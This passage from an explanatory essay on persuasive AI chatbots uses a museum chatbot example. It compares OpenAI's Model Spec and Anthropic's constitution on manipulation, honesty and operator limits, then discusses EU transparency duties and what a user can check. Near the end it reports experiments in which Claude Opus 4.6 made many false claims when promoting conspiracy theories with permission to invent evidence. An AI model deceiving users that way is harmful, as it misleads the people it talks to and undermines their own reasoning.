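Developers have gone further than the law in describing how their models should influence people. Versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public account of how it wants its models to behave, from 2025 prohibited the assistant from ever steering users towards an agenda of its own, whether by psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts or emphasising them selectively. That covers misleading by omission, which many definitions of deception miss. But a ban on pursuing the model's own agenda doesn't by itself rule out pursuing the operator's.

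OpenAI reorganised the document in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* names five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness to intent is the foundation, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets, and instructions are ordinarily the best guide to what people want. This is difficult to apply to a persuasive chatbot because the museum wants the woman to change her mind, while she wants to know about the stars. The list of values doesn't settle whose intention should prevail, though honesty and human agency are both reasons to tell her what the museum is trying to do.

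The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude says that Claude should change people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments. It may appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant, and it shouldn't exploit psychological weaknesses. If Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, the constitution treats this as a sign that something has gone wrong. This test is close to asking whether the woman would endorse the persuader's methods if she knew them, except that Claude has to judge its own conduct.

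Under the constitution, Claude should also protect users' own reasoning by offering balanced perspectives where relevant, being wary of promoting its own views and encouraging people to think independently instead of relying on it. Operators can restrict Claude's tasks, give it a persona and keep their system prompt confidential, but they can't have it deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks, or use false urgency, threats or emotional exploitation against users' interests.

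Anthropic applies its honesty rules to sincere statements, so Claude isn't lying when it argues one side because a user has asked it to. This reasoning fits a chat window labelled "Argue with us about the moon landings" quite well, but it fits a supposedly neutral guide much less well, because the visitor hasn't asked for one side. The difference matters more for a disputed question, such as a proposed tax, than for the landings.

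These rules mainly protect the person in the conversation. If the museum asked Claude to draft a persuasive leaflet, Claude would be helping with advocacy, and the leaflet's readers wouldn't be Claude's users. Claude might still refuse to write something harmful, but it wouldn't owe those readers the balance it owes someone who asks it a question. In this respect, the company's rules resemble the American cases, in which the Court worried more about lawyers talking to people than about lawyers writing to them.

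### What the woman can check

A visitor to the museum's website can see whether a notice tells her she is talking with an AI, whether the museum discloses an aim, and how easily she can close the window. She can also read the developer's published rules and complain if a reply plainly breaks them. But there is no standard wording for her to look for. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems* page says that providers of interactive systems can decide which measures are adequate, while taking the guidelines into account.

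She still can't see the system prompt or any omitted facts. She has no way to establish the fourth element of Article 5, because she can't know what she would have decided without the conversation. Experiments can estimate the average effect on a large group, but she can't tell from that average whether she was affected.

National market surveillance authorities enforce the transparency duties, along with the EU's AI Office for the systems it supervises. No comparable authority checks whether a company's models follow the company's own principles, so outsiders have to test them, and the results don't always match the principles. In the experiments on promoting conspiracy theories, Claude Opus 4.6 made many false claims when it had permission to invent evidence, while GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued the other way. The two companies' rules gave little reason to expect this difference.

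In *Shapero*, the Court suggested filing a copy with a state agency as a remedy. This works for letters because the agency reads the same words as the homeowner. A chatbot has no single text to file. Inspectors could read its system prompt and question it, but they wouldn't know what it had told the woman.

To do that, she needs a complete transcript that she can keep and show to somebody else. Ohralik carried a concealed tape recorder when he visited Holbert, apparently to prove that she had said yes. Holbert later testified that the tape left out how he had introduced himself and offered his services. He replied that it was complete, though he admitted that he hadn't switched it on until he was in her living room.
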